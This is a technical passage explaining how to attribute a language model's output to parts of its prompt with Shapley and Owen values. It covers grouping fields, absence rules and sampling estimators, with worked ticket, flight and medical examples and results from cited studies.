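The analyst starts with the complete prompt and decides which text can receive credit. The rest is the template, which gets no credit even though it influences every score, including that of the reference prompt. This choice depends on the research question. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo answer a Bank of England survey in the role of various British respondents. They wanted to know how news of price rises affected the answers, so they treated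 only the inflation figures in the prompt as players. The survey question and the respondent's description were part of the template.

Moving text from the template to the players changes the reference prompt, and therefore the total credit to divide. Regrouping text that already belongs to the players changes only how that total is divided, as long as the absence rule treats the text the same way.

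The answer instruction usually belongs in the template, since without it the model may rarely begin its reply with E or W. As a player, the instruction can also take a large share of the credit, which is of little use to someone comparing a policy with the data on a case. When Mohammadi made every word of his flight questions a player, the words of the instruction received a median of 40.1% of all credit for Muse Glimmer, measured by absolute value. If the wording of the instruction is in doubt, it is better to use the switch from one wording to another as the player, so that both versions contain a usable instruction. For the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B, replacing "Answer with a single" by "Reply with one" had a median Shapley value of 0.68 log-odds in magnitude, the largest of the ten wording and formatting edits that Mohammadi tried on the flights.

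The next decision is whether to treat a key and its value as one player. If they are one player, the Shapley value of "Severity: 1" measures the effect of telling the model the severity. If the key stays in the template and only the value is a player, the reference prompt has an empty "Severity:" entry, which suggests to the model that someone failed to fill it in. Treating them as two separate players seldom makes sense, because neither "1" nor "Severity:" means much alone. Mohammadi gives a hypothetical case in which "costs" and "$200" add nothing separately and 2 together. Each gets a Shapley value of 1, so half the credit for the price goes to the word "costs". Chaudhary and colleagues treat each key-value pair as one player and write every value without spaces, so that a space always separates two fields.

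Separators and line breaks also need to be assigned to either a field or the template. In the ticket example, each field includes its whole line and the line break at the end, so the reference prompt consists of the two template lines with nothing between them. If the line breaks belonged to the template, the reference prompt would contain three blank lines, and each field's Shapley value would include the effect of filling one. This effect can be large. When Mohammadi inserted five blank lines into a flight question without changing any words, the probability that Google's Gemma 4 12B chose the cheaper flight fell from 0.915 to 0.593.

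In his word-level games, Mohammadi makes each line break a separate player. He also separates the comma after a price from the price, so that the price's player contains only the price. Spaces between words are never players, because removing one would join the words on either side. This detail is rarely worth the extra players when the prompt already has named fields.

Lists are harder to divide. In "Age: 50, Sex: F, Pressure: 170", the commas can't be assigned to individual fields, because removing the last field would leave a dangling comma. A simple solution is to have the software insert commas between whichever fields are present. Each coalition must produce exactly one text, regardless of the order in which its players are added. Players that change non-overlapping stretches of the prompt always meet this condition. If two players would change the same stretch, the analyst has to write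 a rule for the combination or merge them.

A player can include text from separate parts of the prompt. One of Mohammadi's edits changes "Flight" to "Option" in two lines at once, and a customer's name that appears in both a greeting and an account record could likewise be one player.

Before scoring anything, the analyst should print the reference prompt, the complete prompt and a few versions in between, exactly as the model receives them, because the software that formats chat messages can alter the text. Qwen's, for example, removes white space at the edges of a message, so leaving out the first or last field may also remove the space next to it.

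### Why a field should be absent as a whole

If each token is a player, removing one can change a field's value instead of withholding it. Chaudhary and colleagues count four tokens in "Age: 50". Suppose a tokenizer splits the number into "5" and "0". Removing the "5" leaves "Age: 0", which describes a newborn, so the marginal contribution of the "5" to the otherwise complete record is the difference between the results for ages 50 and 0. For the "0", it is the difference between the results for ages 50 and 5. Neither measures the effect of giving the age rather than omitting it, which is what the analyst wanted. The rest of the record may also contradict the new age, for instance by listing an occupation, and the model may respond to the contradiction.

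Deleting individual words or phrases can cause the same problem. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" leaves a report of chest pain. In the hypothetical ticket example, deleting "of severity 1" from the Policy leaves "Escalate every ticket", a stronger rule. A score for that prompt measures the effect of a different policy, but the game is supposed to compare the given policy with no policy.

Token boundaries also differ between models, so "50" may be two players for one model and one for another. Partly for this reason, Mohammadi uses words rather than tokens, and he keeps each value together with its unit, as in "5 hours". Splitting text into smaller players is reasonable when removing one part doesn't change what the others mean. When he adds a description of the respondent to the prompt, he treats each clause, such as "You are 35 years old", as one player.

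### How grouping changes the result

Mohammadi tested the effect of grouping on Qwen 3.8 27B with sixteen flight questions, each describing two flights by price and travel time. He summed the absolute Shapley values and calculated the share that came from the two prices and two travel times. He kept the complete prompts, the reference prompts and the replacement for each absent word the same.

| Grouping | Players | Median share of prices and travel times | Middle half of the questions |
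|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every word a player | 49 | 19.1% | 14.6–24.5% |
| Ten spans, each value with its surrounding words | 10 | 40.8% | 35.8–44.1% |
| The four values, and one player for all other text | 5 | 64.7% | 53.9–71.9% |

Both coarser groupings raised the share on all sixteen questions. With ten spans, part of the increase comes from counting more text, because the span "costs $200," includes whatever credit "costs" and the comma would have received separately. Extra text can't explain the increase in the last row, where the four value players contain the same text as in the first row but have a median share more than three times as large.

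The number of players affects how large these shares look. If every player had equal credit, the four players that contain prices and travel times would together hold 8.2% of it among 49 players, 40% among ten and 80% among five. Mohammadi gives the 8.2% figure and warns that it is simple arithmetic, not a threshold. Even so, the prices and travel times hold more than twice an equal share in the first row and less than an equal share in the last, while someone shown only the percentages would probably conclude that they mattered most in the last row.

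A share also depends on which players the analyst counts. When Mohammadi counted words such as "flights" and "costs" along with the prices and travel times, the median share in the 49-player game rose to 75.7%, even though the Shapley values stayed the same.

Cancellation is one cause of the increase in the five-player game. Two words with Shapley values of +0.5 and −0.5 add 1.0 to the total size of the credit as separate players, but if they don't interact, merging them produces a player with a value of zero. The 45 other words, punctuation marks and line breaks of a flight question push the answer in both directions, so merging them removes some of their credit from the total. If the four values didn't interact with the rest of the text, cancellation would be the only effect, and merging the rest could never lower the four values' share.

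The other cause is that interactions are split differently. An interaction is the part of a joint effect not accounted for by the players' separate effects. The players involved share it equally, as in the simple games of the uniqueness proof, so each player in a three-player interaction gets a third. If the analyst merges two of the three, the merged player and the remaining one each get half.

This can also lower a share, as a hypothetical counterexample by Mohammadi shows. It has three players, of which $a$ is a product attribute and $b$ and $c$ are other text:

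$$v(C)=\mathbf 1[a\in C]-\tfrac13\,\mathbf 1[b\in C]-\mathbf 1[\{a,b,c\}\subseteq C]$$

Each bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and as 0 otherwise. The last term is an interaction of −1 among all three players, so each bears $-\tfrac13$ of it:

$$\phi_a=1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23,\qquad \phi_b=-\tfrac13-\tfrac13=-\tfrac23,\qquad \phi_c=-\tfrac13$$

The sizes add up to $\tfrac53$, and $a$ holds $\tfrac25$ of that, or 40%. Now merge $b$ and $c$. Two players divide the interaction, and each bears $-\tfrac12$:

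$$\phi_a=1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12,\qquad \phi_{bc}=-\tfrac13-\tfrac12=-\tfrac56$$

The sizes add up to $\tfrac43$, and the share of $a$ falls to $\tfrac38$, or 37.5%. $b$ and $c$ do not cancel, because both are negative. The share falls because $a$ is now assigned half of a loss, up from a third. The increases on the flight questions are therefore a finding about those prompts and that model, and another prompt could produce a decrease.

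### Why token values don't add up to a field's value

Adding up the values of a field's tokens does not always give the value of the field. In the counterexample, the values of $b$ and $c$ sum to −1, but the merged player's value is $-\tfrac56$. More generally, take an interaction that involves $k$ pieces of one field and $o$ players outside it. As separate players, the pieces together get $k/(k+o)$ of the interaction. If the field is one player, it gets $1/(1+o)$. The two fractions are equal only if $k=1$ or $o=0$. The sum can therefore be wrong whenever two or more pieces of a field interact jointly with something outside it. This is common in text, since the pieces of a field often mean something only in combination.

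In the hypothetical ticket example, Severity adds 2.0 to the reference prompt's score. Its interaction with Policy is $3.0-0.4-2.0=0.6$, and its interaction with Summary is $2.2-2.0-1.6=-1.4$. If "Severity:" and "1" are instead separate players, and neither has any effect without the other, the eight original scores stay the same.

| Field | Shapley value, Severity as one player | Shapley value, Severity as two players |
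|---|---:|---:|
| Policy | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Severity | 1.60 | 1.47 (sum of two equal values) |
| Summary | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Total | 3.20 | 3.20 |

As one player, Severity gets half of each interaction, so its value is $2.0+0.3-0.7=1.6$. When it is split into two players, they together get two thirds of each interaction, and their values sum to $2.0+0.4-0.93=1.47$. The split also lowers Policy's value and raises Summary's, although the analyst changed neither field.

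The value of a merged field sometimes equals the sum of the separate fields' values. Merging Severity with the Summary gives a player worth 2.5, which is exactly $1.6+0.9$, because the ticket has no interaction among all three fields. Checking only a case like this could mislead an analyst into thinking that values always add up.

An analyst can still legitimately add up a field's token values to shorten a display, as Mohammadi does to show how much credit the question, the option labels and the instruction received in the word-level game. But the analyst shouldn't present the sum as the value the field would have as a single player.

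The same issue arises in the inflation study. The prompt gave separate inflation figures for food, restaurants and cafes, energy, and everything else. Anesti and colleagues merged food with restaurants and cafes, which cut the players from four to three and the coalitions from sixteen to eight for each simulated respondent. They justify the merger by the linearity of the Shapley formula and the saving in computation. However, linearity concerns adding games that have the same players, and doesn't guarantee that a merged player's value equals the sum of its parts' values. If the food, restaurant and energy figures interact jointly, energy gets a third of that interaction before the merger and half of it after.

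This may have affected their numbers, since Anesti and colleagues infer from the results that food and energy prices acted jointly. The merger is easier to defend as a choice of what to measure. The prompt mentions the restaurant figure in brackets right after the food figure, and Anesti and colleagues were interested in the model's response to food prices as a whole. The merged player got 6.18 percentage points of perceived inflation, against 2.79 for energy and 1.76 for everything else. These numbers can't show how much of the 6.18 came from restaurants.

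### Nested fields and the Owen value

Some fields contain other fields. A medical prompt might consist of a guideline and a patient record with a dozen entries. If the record is one player, the analyst can't see which entry mattered. If every entry is a player alongside the guideline, the number of entries affects how much credit the guideline gets.

The Owen value extends the Shapley value to players in predefined groups. It divides the total first among the groups and then divides each group's amount among its members. One way to compute it is to average over only those joining orders in which the members of a group join directly after one another. Suppose there are $m$ groups, and player $i$ belongs to a group $G$ with $g$ members. Let $R$ be any set of the other groups and $Q_R$ all the players in them. The Owen value of player $i$ is

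$$\psi_i=\sum_{R}\;\sum_{T\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(g-|T|-1)!}{g!}\Big[v(Q_R\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(Q_R\cup T)\Big]$$

As Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, explains, every other group is either entirely present or entirely absent, while any subset of the player's own group can be present. (The formula printed there omits the second sum, and would give every member the value of its whole group.)

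Suppose a prompt contains a guideline to refer patients over 65 whose systolic blood pressure is above 160, and a patient record with two entries, Age and Pressure. The two entries form one group, and the guideline forms another. The output score is the log-odds of a referral. Pressure raises the score by 0.6 regardless of what else is present. When all three players are present, the score rises by a further 1.2, because the guideline applies only if both entries are there.

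| Joining order | Guideline adds | Age adds | Pressure adds | Counts for the Owen value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Guideline, Age, Pressure | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | yes |
| Guideline, Pressure, Age | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | yes |
| Age, Pressure, Guideline | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | yes |
| Pressure, Age, Guideline | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | yes |
| Age, Guideline, Pressure | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | no |
| Pressure, Guideline, Age | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | no |
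| Owen value (mean of four orders) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | |
| Shapley value (mean of six orders) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | |

The Owen values of the two entries sum to 1.2, which is what the record would get as a single player. Their Shapley values sum to 1.4. The guideline gets half of the interaction under the Owen value and a third under the Shapley value. If the guideline depended on ten entries at once, its share of the interaction would fall to one eleventh under the Shapley value but remain one half under the Owen value.

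The Owen value gives 0.8 to each part of the split Severity field, "Severity:" and "1". It leaves Policy at 0.7 and Summary at 0.9, their values in the original hypothetical ticket example. An analyst can therefore examine the parts of one field without changing the values of the others.

Zhang divides a reward model's score for a generated text among the text's parts, which a parser arranges in nested groups, and uses Owen values mainly to save computation. The number of evaluations then grows with the square of the number of parts instead of exponentially. For prompt fields, the saving depends on the grouping. A prompt consisting of two six-entry records has 4,096 coalitions, but computing the Owen values requires only 252 of them. If a prompt has one record and every other field is its own group, computing the Owen values requires every coalition.

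## Deciding what replaces an absent field

Every version of a prompt except the complete one lacks at least one field, and the analyst must decide what, if anything, to put in its place. The hypothetical ticket example has so far used the simplest absence rule, which deletes the field's line. The analyst could instead keep the key but leave its value blank, write "unknown", or copy the severity from another ticket.

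### Seven absence rules

The following table applies seven rules to the Severity field.

| Absence rule | Text in place of "Severity: 1" | Question the values answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the field | nothing | What does including a severity line change? |
| Keep the key, empty the value | `Severity:` | What does filling in the line change? |
| Neutral placeholder | `Severity: _` | What does showing the value change, compared with masking it? |
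| The word "unknown" | `Severity: unknown` | What does giving the severity change, compared with saying that nobody knows it? |
| Fixed reference value | `Severity: low` | What does severity 1 change, compared with low severity? |
| Several reference values | the severities of other tickets, one at a time | What does severity 1 change on average, compared with those tickets? |
| Edit to an intact prompt | an earlier wording, such as `Urgency: 1` | What did the new wording change? |

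When the ticket includes Policy and Summary, deleting Severity gives a score of 0.8, as before. Suppose that replacing it with "Severity: unknown" gives 1.1 and replacing it with "Severity: low" gives −0.5 (both new hypothetical figures). The complete prompt scores 2.0 in every case, so the left-out effect of "Severity: 1" is 1.2 with deletion, 0.9 with "unknown" and 2.5 with "low".

Changing what replaces an absent Severity field changes the scores of the four coalitions without Severity, including the reference prompt. If "low" reduced all four scores by 1.3, as it does when Policy and Summary are present, Severity's Shapley value would rise from 1.6 to 2.9 and the total from 3.2 to 4.5. Policy and Summary would keep their values of 0.7 and 0.9. But an equal reduction is unlikely, because a low severity probably matters more when the prompt contains a rule about severity. In that case Policy's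 value would change too, even though the analyst changed only the replacement for Severity.

A Shapley value always compares the complete prompt with a reference, so none of these numbers is the true contribution of Severity. Merrick and Taly, in *The Explanation Game* (2019), trace the disagreements between Shapley methods to their different references. They want the reference to be an explicit part of the question, not a technical detail of the method. "Why did the model escalate this ticket?" is incomplete until the analyst adds "rather than an empty ticket" or "rather than a typical one". Mohammadi credits Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) with the wider point that the values depend on how the analyst defines the game.

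### Deleting a field or emptying it

Deleting the field suits a system in which the field is optional, because the model already receives prompts without it in ordinary use. Chaudhary and colleagues use this rule in TabSHAP.

Deleting a field typically fails because the rest of the prompt still depends on it. In the ticket, Policy mentions severity 1 even when no other line gives the severity. A template that said "Use the severity below" would be worse. The remaining text may also let the model infer the removed value, as the Summary does for the severity. Deleting the line then measures the effect of losing the line, which can be much smaller than the effect of losing the information.

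Keeping the key and emptying the value leaves the layout almost intact and separates the effect of the value from the effect of its label. It is the natural choice if the company's software produces an empty entry whenever data are missing. But a blank can have its own meaning. In a medical record, "Allergies:" with nothing after it could mean the patient has none or that nobody asked. The analyst can't tell from the score how the model interpreted the blank, so it's unclear whether the score measures the effect of new information or of correcting a wrong interpretation.

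### Is a placeholder neutral?

A placeholder marks the gap and keeps every other word in its place. Mohammadi replaces each absent word with an underscore, but removes absent line breaks and absent commas after prices, since an underscore directly after "$200" would merge with the price. He warns that a model may respond strongly to a line of underscores. A prompt with most of its words masked is also unlike ordinary text, so the model's score for it is an extrapolation.

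Mohammadi tested other placeholders in the word-level flight games on Qwen 3.8 27B. He replaced the underscore with an empty string, and then with random tokens from the model's vocabulary in five separate draws. In two further variants, he kept the underscore but changed the output score to the probability of answer A or to its logarithm. For each of the eight alternatives, he recomputed the share of the credit that went to the prices and travel times, which he calls the attribute share, and compared each player's value with its value in the original set-up.

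| Set-up | Median attribute share | Players whose value kept its sign | Median rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Underscores, log-odds (original) | 19.1% | | |
| Empty string | 24.6% | 556 of 784 | 0.67 |
| Random tokens, five draws | 19.4–23.3% | 554–586 of 784 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Probability of A | 16.4% | 695 of 784 | 0.94 |
| Log-probability of A | 24.2% | 684 of 784 | 0.94 |

The prices and travel times received a minority of the credit under every alternative, with a median share between 16.4% and 24.6%. However, this is one summary number for one model, and it does not measure the ranking of the players, which was much less stable. With a different placeholder, the values of 25% to 29% of the players changed sign. Some of these values were probably close to zero, where sampling error alone can reverse the sign. Even so, rank correlations were around 0.6, so an analyst who used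 another placeholder would often have named different words as the most influential. Changing the scale had a much smaller effect on the ranking.

The players in Mohammadi's check were single words and punctuation marks. A prompt with three fields has far fewer gaps to fill, and its ranking may be more stable, but the check can't establish that.

### "Unknown" and PRISM's reference instance

Filling an absent field with "unknown" tells the model that the value is missing, which is itself information. A cautious model may treat a missing severity or test result as a warning sign.

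Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while developing PRISM, a method for estimating probabilities such as a person's risk of stroke (*Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*). In a single query, PRISM asks a language model for the probability with and without a factor, such as an age of 79. Both probabilities are numbers the model writes in its reply, not token probabilities. PRISM converts them to log-odds and takes the difference. Averaging this difference over random sets of the other factors gives the factor's estimated Shapley value.

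A faster version of PRISM puts many partial descriptions into one table, so something has to go into the empty cells. Nan and colleagues warn that leaving them blank or writing "unknown" or "not provided" biases the model, which may then overestimate a person's risk of a disease only because some information is unknown. They give this as a reason for their design, not as a measured result. The hypothetical ticket scores would fit the same pattern, since the model leans further towards escalation when the prompt contains "unknown" (1.1) than when the line is missing (0.8), which leaves less credit for the actual severity.

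An absent field can be filled with the value from a reference instance, an invented case with typical values. In the stroke example, the reference instance is a 40-year-old man who has never smoked and has no hypertension or heart disease. The Shapley value for "age 79" then measures the effect on the prediction of being 79 instead of 40.

PRISM also uses the Shapley values to build a new probability. It adds them to a base value $\phi_0$, which is the log-odds for the reference instance, and converts the sum back:

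$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i\right)}}$$

One of the worked cases is an 82-year-old woman who smokes and has hypertension and heart disease. Hypertension contributes 1.64, age 1.17, smoking 0.85, heart disease 0.66 and her sex −0.08, while the other five factors contribute nothing. Adding the sum of these values, 4.24, to the base log-odds of −4.60 (a 1% risk) gives −0.36, so the rebuilt probability is about 0.41.

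The result depends heavily on the base. Nan and colleagues also asked a model directly about the reference person, and its five answers averaged 0.1%. With that base, the same contributions give the woman a probability of only 0.065. Changing the base doesn't affect the ranking of patients by risk, because it shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount.

If an analyst reads exact log-odds from fixed prompts, adding the Shapley values to the base would only recover the model's original answer, because Shapley values satisfy efficiency. PRISM's rebuilt probability can differ from a direct answer because the model's stated probabilities vary, PRISM uses only a sample of the factor sets, and the base may come from another source.

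Nan and colleagues tested whether the rebuilt probabilities were better, using 300 cases from each of four data sets. One measure was AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. With GPT-4.1-mini, PRISM scored 0.851 on incomes, against 0.819 for the best direct prompting method. On strokes, PRISM scored 0.814 and direct prompting scored 0.816. PRISM's standard errors were 0.02 to 0.03 on these two data sets, so neither comparison is strong evidence of a difference.

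### Zeros and contradictions under a fixed reference

A fixed reference value avoids the ambiguity of "unknown", but a field that matches its reference always gets zero. In PRISM's income data, the reference person is married. Being divorced contributes −0.47 in one worked case and never having married contributes −0.41 in another, while marital status contributes 0.00 for the two married people. Being married may still have influenced the model's estimates of their incomes. Similarly, if the reference severity were "low", Severity would get no credit on a low-severity ticket, even if the low severity were the main reason the model decided to wait.

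The reference value can also contradict the fields that remain. In the hypothetical ticket, "Severity: low" appears with a Summary that begins "Severity 1". Some of the left-out effect of 2.5 may therefore come from the model's response to this contradiction.

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) examine what a fixed reference, or baseline, guarantees, using the baseline Shapley value that Sundararajan and Najmi proposed. The score of a coalition $C$ is $f(\bar x_C, x'_{N\setminus C})$, where $\bar x$ is the actual text and $x'$ is the baseline text, so every absent piece takes its baseline text. Different pieces can have different kinds of baseline. In a sentence about strong earnings, for example, they delete "strong" but replace "earnings" with "financial statement", which keeps the sentence readable.

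Their theorems all have the same form. If the model's score behaves in a certain way whatever the rest of the text contains, the Shapley values behave the same way:

- If changing a field from its baseline to its actual value never lowers the score, its Shapley value is not negative.
- If one possible value of a field never scores lower than another, it gets at least as much credit from the same baseline. Patterns of diminishing or increasing effects also carry over.
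- If including one field in place of another never lowers the score, the first gets at least as much credit.
- When two models are compared, the values satisfy Lundberg and Lee's consistency requirement.

Shapley values average marginal contributions with positive weights, so an inequality that holds for every contribution also holds for the average. The ticket satisfies the third condition when absent fields are deleted. Severity scores higher than Summary both without Policy (0.8 against 0.4) and with it (1.8 against 0.8), so Severity's Shapley value must be at least as large as Summary's.

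Chen and Guo also report a negative result. Suppose field A has a larger effect in one model than field B has in another, whenever the other of the two fields is absent. A can still have a smaller Shapley value than B, because each value also averages in the field's effect when the other field is present, and the condition doesn't restrict that effect.

To illustrate the theorems, Chen and Guo used FinBERT, a model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. A company statement about "strong earnings for this quarter" scored 0.94, and its neutral baseline scored −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, 0.95 was credited to "strong", 0.05 to "earnings" and −0.02 to "for this quarter". Replacing "strong" with "stable" lowered the score only to 0.87, but the credit for the adjective fell to 0.57 and that for "earnings" rose to 0.34. The second theorem predicts this smaller credit for the weaker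 adjective. Examples like this mostly show how to apply the theorems, since the conclusions follow mathematically wherever the conditions hold.

In a larger example that is closer to prompt fields, Chen and Guo had ChatGPT-5.2 rate the risk described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10, treating the text under each risk heading as one player. They consider two baselines natural for long documents. Replacing absent sections with empty text shows how much each section adds to the score, while replacing them with last year's text shows how each section's changes affected the score.

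With an empty baseline, the 2022 report of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, received an average score of 10.0. Credit risks accounted for 4.04 of this and market and liquidity risks for 2.75. Wells Fargo's 2024 report also scored 10.0, so the score couldn't distinguish the two banks. At the top of the scale, removing one section may have little effect if the others are alarming enough. Chen and Guo used the previous year's text as the baseline for the shoe company Crocs. With that baseline, an unchanged section gets zero, however serious the risks it describes.

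### Averaging over several references

When no single ticket is an obvious point of comparison, the analyst can use many. *The Explanation Game* recommends starting with a question that determines which references are relevant, such as "Why did the model escalate this ticket but not the others from the same week?" The analyst then draws references from that group, computes the Shapley values separately for each one, and summarises the results, most commonly by taking the mean. By additivity, the mean of a field's values equals its value in a single game whose gains are averaged over the references.

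The mean can hide large differences between references. Suppose half of the references have low severity and half have severity 1. In the hypothetical ticket, the left-out effect of Severity is 2.5 against a low-severity reference and zero against a severity-1 reference, which leaves the field unchanged. The mean is 1.25, but no single reference gives a result near that number, so the spread of the values is worth examining along with the mean.

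The mean also depends on which tickets are in the sample. A sample from a week with a major outage would contain more severity 1 tickets and would lower the credit for Severity, even though the ticket being explained and the model stayed the same. Filling in an absent field based on the fields that are present would avoid some contradictions, but the credits would then measure something different.

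Each reference requires its own prompts, except for the complete prompt, which all references share. With fifty references, the three-field ticket therefore needs up to $50\times7+1=351$ model calls instead of eight.

### Edits to an intact prompt

The last rule, which Mohammadi uses for his wording and formatting edits, leaves no gap in any version of the prompt. It suits a company that wants to know which revisions to its prompt altered the model's answers.

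When an absent field is replaced with its previous version, the Shapley values describe only the effect of the changes. Suppose last month's Policy required escalation for tickets of severity 1 or 2, and the new one requires it only for severity 1. Both versions require escalation on a ticket of severity 1, so switching between them would probably have a Shapley value near zero. Deleting Policy instead gives it a value of 0.7 in the ticket example, so a manager would be wrong to take the near-zero value as evidence that the model ignores the policy.

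Mohammadi's results also suggest that values for edits and values for words aren't interchangeable. For each edit to the flight questions, he compared the size of its Shapley value with the total credit of the words it touched, where absent words were replaced with underscores. The median rank correlation was between 0.07 and 0.27 for the four models. Both calculations can be correct, since one measures the effect of changing a phrase and the other measures the effect of unmasking it.

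Edits can also produce an inconsistent prompt when only some of them are applied. If one edit renames the field from "Severity" to "Urgency" and another makes the same change in Policy, applying only one leaves the rule and the field with different names. The analyst can avoid this by treating the two edits as one player.

Different fields in the same prompt can have different absence rules. For the ticket, an analyst might delete Policy, because the company is considering doing without it, but replace Severity with "low", because every real ticket has a severity. The published result should include the full reference prompt and its score, since a reader can't interpret the total without them. If a field has no natural replacement, it is worth trying two or three rules to see whether the signs and ranking of the values change. For the ticket, each additional rule for Severity requires only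 four new model calls, one for each coalition without that field.

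## Computing the values and their error

Once the analyst has fixed the output score, the fields and the absence rules, the Shapley values follow by arithmetic. With up to about twelve fields, scoring every coalition is usually practical and gives exact values. Longer lists need sampling, which adds an error that the analyst can estimate and report.

### Exact values

The exact calculation has four steps:

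1. List all $2^n$ coalitions and render the prompt for each one.
2. Score each prompt once and store the result.
3. For each field, apply the coalition formula for the Shapley value to the stored scores.
4. Check that the values sum to the score of the complete prompt minus the score of the reference prompt.

Each additional field doubles the number of prompts, so eight fields need 256, twelve need 4,096 and twenty need 1,048,576. The model calls take nearly all the time. With twelve fields, the third step consists of 24,576 subtractions, which a computer does in well under a second.

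Storing the scores matters because each one is used in $n$ of these subtractions. For twelve fields, a program that called the model again for each use would make 49,152 calls instead of 4,096.

Mohammadi calculated exact values for his wording and formatting edits, which required 2,048 prompts for each flight question and 4,096 for each hotel or smartphone question. Across all his experiments, he scored about 25.5 million prompts on four models he ran locally. Computing exact values for twenty fields is therefore feasible for one important prompt on an open-weight model, but repeating it for a thousand tickets would take a lot of compute.

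### Sampling joining orders

The usual alternative is to average over a random sample of joining orders:

1. Draw an order of the fields at random, with every order equally likely.
2. Start from the reference prompt and add the fields in that order, scoring the prompt after each addition.
3. Record how much the score changed when each field joined.
4. Repeat this for $T$ orders and average each field's recorded changes.

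If $\Delta_i^{(t)}$ is the marginal contribution of field $i$ in the $t$-th order, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_i^{(t)},\qquad \mathrm{se}(\hat\phi_i)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t\big(\Delta_i^{(t)}-\hat\phi_i\big)^2}{T(T-1)}}$$

The standard error is the standard deviation of the marginal contributions divided by $\sqrt T$. If a field's contributions have a standard deviation of 1.5 log-odds, 1,000 orders give an error of 0.047 and 225 orders give 0.1. A standard deviation of 1.5 is realistic for an influential piece of text. For the letter B in the answer instruction, Mohammadi reports a standard error of 0.05 after 1,000 orders, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.6.

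He also tested the method on a flight question divided into ten players, for which he had exact values. The largest error for any player was 0.21 log-odds after 100 orders, 0.071 after 1,000 and 0.025 after 10,000. Every exact value lay within 1.96 standard errors of its estimate, although one question can't establish that this always holds.

Each order requires at most $n-1$ new prompts, because all orders share the reference prompt and the complete prompt. With twenty fields, 1,000 orders require at most 19,002 prompts, under 2% of the 1,048,576 needed to compute the values exactly. With twelve fields, 1,000 orders could require up to 11,002 scores, but there are only 4,096 different prompts, so the analyst might as well score them all and compute the values exactly.

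The efficiency check from the exact calculation does not measure sampling error. The contributions in any single order sum to the total, so the estimates pass the check no matter how few orders the analyst has drawn.

To compare two fields, the analyst should subtract one field's contribution from the other's within each order and calculate the standard error from those differences, because the two contributions are related. In the hypothetical ticket example, the standard deviation across the six orders is 0.66 for Severity's contributions and 0.70 for the Summary's. If they were independent, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 0.96. The actual figure is 1.33, because both fields reveal the severity and whichever joins first gets most of the credit for it.

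Mohammadi estimates the error in a field's share of the total credit by resampling whole orders with replacement, recalculating the share each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling whole orders keeps the relationship between the fields intact. The method works less well when values are close to zero, because the share is calculated from absolute values, and the absolute value of an estimate is positive even if the true value is zero.

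### Running each order in reverse

A simple improvement is to follow each random order with its reverse. A field that joins early in one order joins late in the other, so an unusually high contribution is often paired with an unusually low one. In the hypothetical ticket example, Severity adds 2.6 in the order Policy, Severity, Summary and 0.6 in the reverse order. The average is 1.6, its exact Shapley value. In this example, averaging any order with its reverse gives the exact values for all three fields.

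This happens because the ticket has interactions only between pairs of fields. Each member of a pair joins after the other in one of the two orders, so each gets half of their interaction. Interactions among three or more fields still leave an error. If three fields act only together, the last to join gets all the credit in each order, and the middle one gets none in either. That case requires averaging over many orders, but for the same number of orders, reversed pairs give half the variance of independent draws.

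Pairing can make the estimate less accurate if a field contributes a lot when it joins first or last and little in between, because both orders in a pair then err in the same direction. The standard error shows whether this has happened only if the analyst calculates it from the pair averages, rather than treating the two orders as independent.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP arrives at Shapley values by regression. It looks for one number per field such that the numbers of the fields in a coalition add up, as nearly as possible, to that coalition's gain. As *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) states the problem, the Shapley values minimise

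$$\sum_{\emptyset\neq C\subsetneq N}\mu(|C|)\Big[v(C)-\sum_{i\in C}\phi_i\Big]^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=v(N),\qquad \mu(c)=\binom{n-2}{c-1}^{-1}$$

With three fields, every coalition in the sum has a weight of 1. In the hypothetical ticket example, the gain from Policy and Severity together is 3.0 and the total is 3.2, so the constraint leaves 0.2 for the Summary. The gain from the Summary alone is 1.6, and the best compromise between the two is their midpoint, 0.9. In the same way, Policy gets 0.7, midway between 0.4 and 1.0, and Severity gets 1.6, midway between 2.0 and 1.2. The three values already sum to 3.2.

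Solving the full problem requires all $2^n$ scores, so in practice the analyst fits the regression to a sample of coalitions. *The Explanation Game* describes drawing coalitions with probabilities proportional to $\mu$ and giving each draw equal weight. Very small and very large coalitions dominate such a sample. With ten fields, 39% of the draws fall on the twenty coalitions that contain one field or nine, so many draws are repeats. Storing the scores avoids recomputing them, but the number of repeats still varies by chance and adds noise to the weights. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for R and Python, describes a correction by Olsen and Jullum that replaces these random frequencies with weights based on the probability of drawing each coalition at least once.

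Pairing also helps here. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, propose scoring each sampled coalition along with its complement, the coalition of all the fields it lacks. Pairing a joining order with its reverse does the same thing, since the fields that come first in one come last in the other. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) attributes the benefit to the negative correlation between the scores of a coalition and its complement. Covert and Lee proved that pairing reduces variance, even after counting the extra model calls, for a modified version of KernelSHAP on games that meet a certain condition. In experiments, they found a similar reduction for the original version. *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved that paired sampling is beneficial and gave an example in which 256 samples produced very accurate estimates on average.

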